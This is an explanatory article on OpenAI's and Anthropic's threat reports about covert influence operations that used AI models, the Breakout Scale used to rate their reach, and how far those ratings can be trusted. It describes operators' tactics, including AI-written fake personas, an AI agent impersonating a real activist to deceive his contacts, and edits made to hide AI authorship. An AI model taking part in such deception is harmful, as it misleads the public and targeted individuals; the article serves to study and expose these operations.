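# The low reach of AI-assisted covert influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports

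## What does the Breakout Scale measure?

Since May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published reports on covert influence operations that used its AI models. Most of these operations reached few real people. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, and few have scored above a two, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). Several scored higher in 2026, however, and in October OpenAI gave a Russian operation a five and an Iranian one a four.

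A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and the wording has hardly changed since. Concealment is essential, so a government that pays people to pose as worried local parents is running a covert operation, but one that argues its case on its own television channel is not, however slanted the programme. Operators usually work through personas, which are invented identities such as a fake journalist or citizen, and through websites that pass for news outlets.

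The operators of the five campaigns in the 2024 report used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate and proofread text, invent names and biographies for accounts, and debug code. They also posted material that people had written by hand or copied from elsewhere on the internet.

### The author of the scale and the threat reports

Ben Nimmo devised the scale. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto, he recalls studying medieval languages and literature, then working as a journalist in Eastern Europe, where he came across Russian influence activity in the Baltic states in the early 2000s. He later co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates such activity from public evidence. He was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, when the Brookings Institution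 published his scale in 2020. After three years at Meta, he joined OpenAI in 2024 and became a principal investigator.

His team looks for people who misuse the company's models, bans their accounts, shares what it has learned with other companies and publishes some of the cases in threat reports. The reports vary in scope. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published that February, covers scams as well as influence operations, while OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers only the Russian and Iranian operations that scored five and four. A typical case describes who the operators appear to be, what they asked the models to do and what they did by other means. The rating comes at the end, under the heading "Impact".

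OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes its contents as a sample of case studies and a snapshot of the company's understanding. A count of low ratings in the reports therefore includes only the operations that OpenAI caught and chose to write about.

### Why the scale tracks spread

It is hard to tell whether an influence operation worked, partly because "impact" can mean several things. EU DisinfoLab, a European organisation that studies disinformation, points out that the word might refer to online reach, real-world outcomes, or shifts in attitudes and behaviour. Many people mean something like persuasive effect, which is the change in a person's attitude or behaviour caused by a message they have seen. To measure it, an investigator would have to know who saw the posts, what those people believed beforehand, and what they would have believed if they hadn't seen the posts.

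*The Breakout Scale*, the 2020 Brookings paper in which Nimmo proposed the scale, notes that operators themselves find it hard to measure their results. Investigators find it even harder because they rarely have reliable information about the operators' aims.

Nimmo avoided the problem by leaving changed minds out of the measurement. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that an analyst can apply the scale without measuring any change in the targets' behaviour. Analysts instead use posts, news articles, public statements and events, which are available immediately and can be checked by other investigators. Investigators had already used some of this evidence, counting views, reactions and prominent sharers, but those figures described individual platforms and gave no common measure across them.

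Nimmo set out the reasoning more fully in a chapter for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), a collection from the Carnegie Endowment. An operation can affect an audience only if that audience sees its content, but content that many people see may still not influence any of them. He therefore writes of "potential impact" and says that measuring the actual effect on a society would take later analysis of much larger data sets. OpenAI has used the term more loosely, introducing the scale in its 2024 report as a measure of impact, without the qualifier.

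Because the Breakout Scale emphasizes spread, it also suits operations meant to go viral better than those that don't need wide exposure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* starts from this limitation.

### The six categories

Nimmo modeled the scale's numbered categories on those used for tropical storms. An investigator places an operation in one of the lower three categories according to how many platforms carry its content and how many communities see it. A community is a set of like-minded people who draw on a common source and regard themselves as a group, such as the members of a Facebook group, a cluster of accounts that follow one another, or the readers of a local newspaper. The upper three categories depend on particular events.

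| Category | How far the content has travelled | An example from Nimmo's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet one another and that no one else retweets |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or several communities but one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
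| Three | Several social media platforms and several communities | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the mainstream press covered them |
| Four | Out of social media and into the mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article on Starbucks and refugees that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities and political candidates | The British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiling leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
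| Six | A policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

Breakout, which gives the scale its name, is the spread of an operation's content beyond the place or community where it started, regardless of audience size. Nimmo's chapter puts a hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of followers in Category One if its posts stay among those followers, who already agree with them. An operation that reached a few dozen people in each of several communities, on two platforms, would be in Category Three.

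A newspaper can move an operation into Category Four by reporting its claims uncritically, even without endorsing them, because the claims then reach people who may not use social media at all. Nimmo ranks a celebrity above a newspaper because a candidate for office who repeats a false story will probably prompt coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star who repeats it will reach fans who may have no interest in the news.

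Nimmo's 2020 and 2022 definitions of Category Six differ somewhat. In the 2020 version, an operation qualifies if it brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. Even a call for violence from an account with no followers would seem to be enough. In the 2022 version, the operation must cause a direct effect in the world or pose a credible risk of one, and a credible risk requires detailed signs of both intent and ability. Organising protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place would meet that test, but issuing generic threats would not.

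A long campaign's reach varies from week to week, so Nimmo treats it as a series of moments, each with its own category. His example is Spamouflage, a Chinese network that he named in 2019. In November 2020 its operators posted a video about the pandemic in the United States on YouTube, Twitter, and a Facebook page with zero followers. Only a cluster of probable bots retweeted it, which made it a Category Two moment. Another of the network's pandemic videos went out on the same three platforms, but it reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo rates the campaign as consistently Category Two, with occasional breakthroughs to Five. If a report gives a long operation only one category, readers can't tell whether it describes the operation's usual reach or its peak.

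### An invented operation, step by step

Suppose a hidden group wants to discredit a new road bridge. It runs thirty fake accounts on X, which claim that the builders used cracked steel. The accounts repost one another and nobody else joins in, which puts the operation in Category One.

The group now also posts the same claim on Facebook and Telegram, but still no outsider shares it. The operation has reached Category Two because it is on several platforms but in only one community. It would be in the same category if it had stayed on X but spread there among both cyclists and supporters of the opposition party.

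Next, real cyclists and opposition supporters start sharing the claim on all three platforms, which moves the operation to Category Three. It reaches Category Four when a regional newspaper runs an article on drivers' fears and embeds one of the posts without checking who wrote it. It reaches Category Five when a well-known singer repeats the claim to her fans, and Category Six when the transport ministry closes the bridge for an inspection because of the claim.

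An operation can skip stages. If the singer had seen the claim while it was still only on X, the operation would have gone straight from One to Five. Secondary Infektion went from Two to Five when Corbyn used the leaked trade documents. The ratings also do not depend on whether readers believed the newspaper article, so an investigator can assign a category without knowing whether any driver came to distrust the bridge.

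Nimmo meant the category to guide what investigators do next. They might keep quietly watching an operation in Category One or Two until they are confident who runs it. For a Category Three operation, he suggests telling the platforms first and holding off on telling the public, since publicity could push the operation into Category Four. Operations in Category Five or Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure.

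### How OpenAI reaches a rating

An outside investigator typically starts from suspicious posts and works back to the people behind them. OpenAI can start with the operators, because it can see what they typed and what its models produced. A single request for a political comment proves little, and OpenAI (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour across many interactions. Once investigators have identified a group of accounts, they look for the generated text on public platforms, check its engagement figures, and see whether anyone outside the operation has picked it up.

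OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces one operation from its prompts to its rating on the Breakout Scale. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their origin. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts with an address in Israel. Investigators found the resulting posts on several platforms: X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Their spread across communities was harder to judge. Typical posts had few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, citing some signs that it had reached authentic audiences.

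That rating covers the whole operation, including the parts made without OpenAI's models. The articles on the institute's website did not come from those models, and 34 of the 36 that investigators checked were copies of work published elsewhere. The rating therefore does not measure uplift, which is the difference between an operation that uses AI and the same operation without it.

A low rating depends on investigators finding no evidence of wider spread. For example, OpenAI assigned Category One to a campaign that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It found the campaign's posts only on X, most with little or no visible engagement, and it found no sign that the claims had spread beyond X or that real accounts with a large reach had repeated them.

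Investigators also have to judge how much of the engagement is authentic, meaning views, replies and shares from real people outside the operation. Some operators have used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, which makes the posts seem to attract more discussion than they do. Follower counts can also be misleading. OpenAI describes an X account called Focus Lens News that had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. That history is typical of a hijacked and repurposed account, so the followers may never have chosen to follow Focus Lens News.

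OpenAI can see much less of what happens to text once it leaves the company's systems. It acknowledged in its 2024 report that it does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. Private messaging is especially hard for investigators to track. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, a Brazilian data analyst who also contributed to the Carnegie collection, explains that everyone who receives a forwarded WhatsApp message holds a separate copy and can upload it to any other network. Researchers, he says, can hardly trace the route in between. Copies that investigators never find cannot raise a rating, so a published category is best read as the furthest spread that OpenAI could document, and the true spread may have been wider.

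OpenAI also cannot see what operators do with other companies' models. Nimmo told Sciutto about a Russian operation, Stop News, whose operators asked ChatGPT for video scripts and then apparently made the videos with another company's tool. Often OpenAI sees a plan and never learns whether anyone carried it out. After a ban, it loses even this partial view. One operation's accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned its operators, then resumed with text from another source. Some months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where the operators had gone after that.

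## What ratings has OpenAI given since 2024?

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table covers about half of them. Most of the rated operations are in Category Two or below, two are in Category Three, and five reached Category Four or Five after getting articles or stories into news outlets.

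The last column gives OpenAI's stated reason for each rating. For the two October 2026 operations, it gives the main evidence of how far they spread.

| Date of report | Operation | Apparent origin | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar; Doppelganger | Russia | Two or below | No breakout into authentic communities |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Two or below | No breakout into authentic communities |
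| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Two or below | No breakout into authentic communities |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel (a commercial company) | Two or below | No breakout into authentic communities |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Three, lowered to Two a year later | Apparent partnerships with UK-based websites |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | Probably China | Four | Wide readership of the Latin American news sites that ran its articles |
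| February 2025 | Accounts working for IUVM and STORM-2035 | Iran | Low end of Two | Several platforms, but no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus (its public posts only) | Probably China | Low end of Two | Several platforms, but little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content |
| October 2025 | Stop News, resumed | Russia | Two | Several platforms, but no significant breakout |
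| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay; probably also Argentina and Kazakhstan | Low end of Four | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Probably Russia | Low end of Four | Articles on African news sites |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Probably Russia | Top of Three | Wide spread across social media |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | Probably China | One | One platform, no evidence of breakout |
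| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | Probably China | No rating in the report | None |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low end of Three | Several platforms, some signs of reaching authentic audiences |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Five | Stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, a reaction from a member of the European Parliament, official denials |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Four for its articles, Two for its comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few reactions to the comments |

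The operations outside the table differed in subject and method. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes an operation that posted comments on X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan. A self-styled youth organisation tried to sway Ghana's 2024 presidential election, and OpenAI found that the people running it used ChatGPT largely to write comments on its own posts. Nine-emdash Line, a Chinese operation in the October 2025 report, used fake X accounts to share images about President Marcos of the Philippines.

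Data Center Bandwagon, listed in the table under June 2026, has no rating in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). That report covers two campaigns and rates only the other, Tech and Tariffs, as Category One. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", but the Two does not appear in the report or in OpenAI's separate page on the campaign, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026).

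Both campaigns used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons. Data Center Bandwagon's English comments and comic strips blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. Its operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, posted them on X while posing as Americans. Tech and Tariffs attacked American tariffs, and its users told ChatGPT to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user described the campaign's accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI found little authentic engagement with either campaign.

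### Two typical low-reach operations

The Iranian accounts in the February 2025 report are a good example of activity at the low end of Category Two. OpenAI banned five ChatGPT accounts that had generated a small number of tweets and articles for IUVM and STORM-2035, two operations that outside analysts had treated as separate. One of the five had generated material for both. ChatGPT wrote in English, French and Spanish, and people posted the text on the operations' websites and X accounts. One operator seems to have reworded the articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection.

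Hardly anyone responded. The X account of al-Sarira, one of the websites, followed 895 accounts but had only 157 followers. Its tweets typically drew fewer than ten engagements, if any. Some of the banned users asked ChatGPT for help with English and Spanish teaching materials more often than they used it for influence work.

The operators of Stop News put in far more effort. The operation appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators would paste in a long Russian text, ask for a video script, and then ask for a French translation, a description and hashtags. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video-generation prompt for each. They posted the videos on YouTube and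 TikTok, and many featured an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia's role in Africa.

The main X account of the operation's African news brand had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's channels had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 videos on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total, an average of about 5,100 each, with individual counts ranging from 87 to 63,300. Although tens of thousands of people may have watched a Stop News video, OpenAI kept the operation at Two because it saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media.

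Stop News is also the only operation in the table whose rating OpenAI has lowered. OpenAI originally rated it a Three, largely because it seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with UK-based websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later concluded that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the websites to add their own content without the administrators' knowledge.

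### Large followings without press coverage

Fish Food had a much bigger potential audience than any of these operations. Its operators had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. They asked ChatGPT for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under the Rybar name. They also asked for batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got there.

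Many of those accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and a few posts drew large audiences. But OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet amplify the content, and it placed the operation at the top of Category Three. One user also asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

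The International Burke Institute campaign put more effort into looking respectable. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three people on the list were its own current or former experts, and that none of the three had heard of the institute.

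The operators used ChatGPT for a narrow set of tasks. Besides the promotional posts, it wrote replies to Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. It also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and drew logos for a dozen channels. Whoever copied the website's articles sometimes credited the wrong author. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

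### Articles in real news outlets

The earliest rating of Four dates from February 2025. OpenAI found that users who were probably in China had asked ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles criticised the United States over problems such as homelessness, fentanyl and political violence, and news sites often ran them the day ChatGPT produced them. OpenAI listed 19 of them in eight outlets, including *La República* in Peru and *El Universal* in Mexico.

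People had to arrange publication of the Spanish articles, and they probably paid for some of it. One article was labelled as sponsored, and a user asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI therefore named the operation Sponsored Discontent. The same users generated English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and the comments got minimal engagement on X. OpenAI could not establish how many people had read the Spanish articles, and based its rating of Four on the outlets' wide readership.

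The No Bell operation got its articles published under the name of an invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. His author photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles online, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

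A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated long articles about African politics, as well as Facebook posts. Many of the articles appeared under Godsin's name. The user sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which they said came from their manager. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI based its low Four rating on the articles that appeared on African news sites.

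Trolling Stone promoted a much narrower cause, the defense of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested. The operators used ChatGPT to write general news items for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and write comments on those articles. The people running the operation gave instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Someone removed the em dashes from ChatGPT's text for at least one article before publication, apparently to hide its source.

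The operation is named after its comments under posts by *Rolling Stone Argentina*, which had published an unflattering article on Rudnev. Two accounts complained about the Rudnev coverage beneath an Instagram post about the singer Santiago Motorizado, and one of them got the reply "eh????". The operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten engagements. OpenAI still rated it at the low end of Four because a few of its articles appeared in regional news outlets. OpenAI could not confirm how the outlets came to accept them.

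### Seven fake journalists

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, placed articles on a larger scale. From July 2025, its operators posed as seven invented journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in roughly a dozen outlets. Most were small or medium-sized, but Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

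The operators used ChatGPT to polish the long English articles and draft emails to editors, but they ran the personas and dealt with the publications themselves. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This is some evidence that AI made the operation more effective, but nobody has compared it with a version run without AI.

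One of the personas posted articles in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. Such articles are easier to place than ones an editor must accept, and the "almost 100" may include both kinds.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles a Four and the comments a Two.

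### A front research centre and its forgeries

Dark Clark, the Russian operation, is the only one rated Five. Its operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in several countries there, especially Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which had a fictitious head, "Mia Clark", and presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

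The centre's local employees were real people who did research in good faith and apparently had no idea that they were working for a Russian group. They seem to have produced most of what the centre published, so its material was largely original, whereas the Burke Institute had mostly copied its articles. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports about the centre for their superiors. Some of these reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire, and Johnson notes that this helped convince OpenAI that the Russians were running the centre and not merely watching it.

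Antoniuk reports that ChatGPT also helped the operators create fake leaked documents and script fake audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

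Also in May, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some quoting a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction is the clearest known example in this case of the high-profile amplification that Category Five requires.

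OpenAI did not accept the operators' claims of success. The operators had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims "cannot be taken at face value".

OpenAI had rated three operations Category Four before its October report. It rated Sponsored Discontent a Four 20 months earlier and gave low-end Fours to Trolling Stone and No Bell in February 2026. Bogus Bylines, also a Four, placed more articles than those operations are known to have placed. Johnson presents the October report as the first in which OpenAI disclosed campaigns it considers high-impact, which is true only if a campaign must reach Category Five to count as high-impact. Bot Mutiny gives OpenAI's narrower claim that Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation it had disrupted.

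### Why the high ratings involve the press

OpenAI has concluded from its 30 cases that campaigns that place material in established media generally appear to reach more people than those that rely on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The ratings alone are weak support for this, because the result depends partly on how the scale is defined. An article in a regional newspaper is enough for Category Four, however few people read it. OpenAI rated Fish Food Category Three, although it could draw on a channel with 1.4 million subscribers, and put Trolling Stone, whose typical pages each had a few hundred followers, at the low end of Category Four.

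Comparisons within a single operation are better evidence. The operators of Sponsored Discontent and Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT for both comments and articles. In both operations, the comments drew little response, while the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. An AI model can write either quickly, but the operators also needed outlets willing to run the articles. They found outlets by pitching to editors, using open community pages and, in at least one case, probably paying.

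## How far can the ratings be trusted?

### Operations that OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI's ratings leave out operators who hide well or who use other companies' models. If those operators reach more people than the ones OpenAI catches, the ratings make covert influence operations look weaker than they are.

A case from February 2026 shows how an operation can continue without OpenAI seeing it. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who has since become prime minister, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan called for negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts about American tariffs to draw attention away from China. ChatGPT refused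 to help. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". Their reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in other provinces, and thousands of accounts spread over Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports also described AI models that the teams ran locally, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. No AI company can read the prompts that operators give to a model running on their own computers. OpenAI learned of the campaign because one person also wanted ChatGPT's help with planning and paperwork.

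The campaign seems to have gained little by doing without ChatGPT. Investigators followed a hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", to X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. They also found a YouTube channel, where no video about Takaichi had more than four views in late November. The tweets typically had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so some posts may have done better before investigators looked.

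The user's figures for the wider effort are also low. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. The unit had little reason to understate its results to its superiors.

The choice of which cases to publish can also push ratings up. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If OpenAI does the same, unremarkable failures go unpublished. Early bans can push ratings down, because an AI company may catch operators while they are still writing their material, before the operation has had time to find an audience.

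Researchers who do not depend on an AI company's logs have mostly found low reach too. In the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed AI-enabled operations that Graphika and others had documented, and concluded from engagement figures that the operations still had limited ability to reach real audiences. They also cite Meta, which judged that the effect of AI on the 2024 elections it monitored was "modest and limited in scope". A possible exception among their cases is CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts got minimal engagement, but VIGINUM reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

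The most ambitious system on record became known through a leak of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. A discussion published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, covered GoLaxy's operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the documents suggest, but such a campaign would also be the hardest kind to find.

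### A second company's ratings

Anthropic's September 2026 report offers a separate sample, rated on the same scale. It covers nine influence cases.

| Operation | Category | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station, Telegram channels, local news outlets |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three | Several platforms; channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried the content |
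| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three | Several social media platforms |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Two | No spread beyond its own websites and accounts |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, no breakout |
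| Network aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile | Two | Its own media and amplifier accounts |
| Political posts in Kenya | One | One platform, no real people reached |
| Four accounts producing material for Russian state media | None given | None given |

Only one of the eight rated operations is above Category Three, but some of the Category Three ratings look too high. Nimmo's definition requires an operation to spread in several communities as well as on several platforms. Anthropic cited only platforms when it explained the Emirati rating, and it found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. A stricter analyst could have put both operations in Category Two.

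The Four is also debatable. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the radio station in 2017. Broadcasts on the operators' own station are not a breakout into the independent press, so the rating depends on the other local outlets that carried the material. A difference of one category between two operations may therefore reflect the analyst's judgement more than the audience each operation reached.

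### A company rating misuse of its own product

OpenAI has an interest in low ratings, since evidence that ChatGPT helps propagandists reach large audiences would invite regulation and bad press. It also employs Nimmo, who devised the scale. But he published it four years before he joined the company, and anyone can compare a rating with his definitions. The evidence behind a rating is harder to check, because only OpenAI has the operators' prompts.

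The high ratings are some evidence of OpenAI's candour, although they are less embarrassing for the company than they might seem. It gave its only Five to Dark Clark, and Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. A Five for an operation whose success had plainly depended on ChatGPT would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns is a better test, because in this case the company had an interest in a high rating rather than a low one. The campaigns criticised American data centres, on which OpenAI depends, and spread false claims about ChatGPT. A high rating would have helped to portray opposition to data centres as foreign propaganda. OpenAI called data centres part of "a foundation of US technological leadership", but it also acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns,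 and it found no meaningful breakout.

OpenAI also publishes details that outsiders can follow up, such as account names, web addresses, hashtags and dated follower counts. In the "cyber special operations" case, the user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living Chinese dissident. Investigators matched this description to a 2023 report by Voice of America's Chinese service and to an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee".

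Research by VIGINUM and others led OpenAI to lower one rating, that of the Stop News operation. The change made an operation that used ChatGPT look less successful, so it is weak evidence of how readily OpenAI would raise a rating.

Other companies' findings are only a partial check on this bias. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* notes that Meta reached a similar conclusion about reach in 2024, but Meta was judging its own platforms, and Anthropic judges the misuse of its own models. Graphika does not sell a chatbot or run a social network, but it used to employ Nimmo.

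### What the scale leaves out

The categories are ordinal, so they rank operations without measuring the distance between them. A Four is not twice a Two, and an average of several ratings has no clear meaning. A higher category also does not always mean a bigger audience. Trolling Stone was rated a low Four even though most of its Facebook posts had single-digit engagement. Shadow Play, a pro-China network that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe, gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers on at least 30 YouTube channels. An operation confined to YouTube cannot be rated above Two on social media spread alone, however many people watch it.

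The scale suits harassment badly because harassment can succeed even if only its target sees it. The "cyber special operations" user described posting abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, provoking him into arguing back, and then filing thousands of complaints about his answers. The user claimed that X had restricted his account as a result. OpenAI could not confirm the cause, but the account was restricted in late November 2025, and a search for his name brought up impostors. The user also wrote of operators who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

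According to the same reports, some targets lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI wrote that these claims "should not be taken lightly", but noted that Hui's account and two others the user had named as targets were still active. An investigator might interpret Category Six, which covers direct effects in the world, broadly enough to include driving a dissident offline. Otherwise, a campaign of this kind would be rated Category One or Two.

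Private conversations pose a similar problem. Operators in the MEK-aligned network told an AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Two, which accurately reflects how far its public content had spread but does not account for the deceived contacts.

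Anthropic had encountered a version of this problem a year earlier. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for paying clients. The business used Claude to write replies in each persona's voice and language and to draft prompts for image generators. It also used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims.

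The operators kept a structured file of each persona's attributes, past engagement and themes so that it stayed consistent across platforms. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they told the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. The personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation, discussed energy security with Europeans and cultural identity with Iranians, and supported political figures in Albania and Kenya. The themes resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not establish who the clients were.

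None of this content went viral, and the operators do not seem to have wanted it to. They promoted moderate views and aimed for long-term engagement. Their accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure may include every user whose post a persona liked, so it does not show how many people replied. On the Breakout Scale the operation would be a Category Two, or a Three if it had entered several communities, but neither category measures whether the personas had earned anyone's trust.

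OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) later linked the operation Anthropic reported to the actor behind A2Z, which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI had described a set of social media comments, whereas Anthropic saw a business with several clients.

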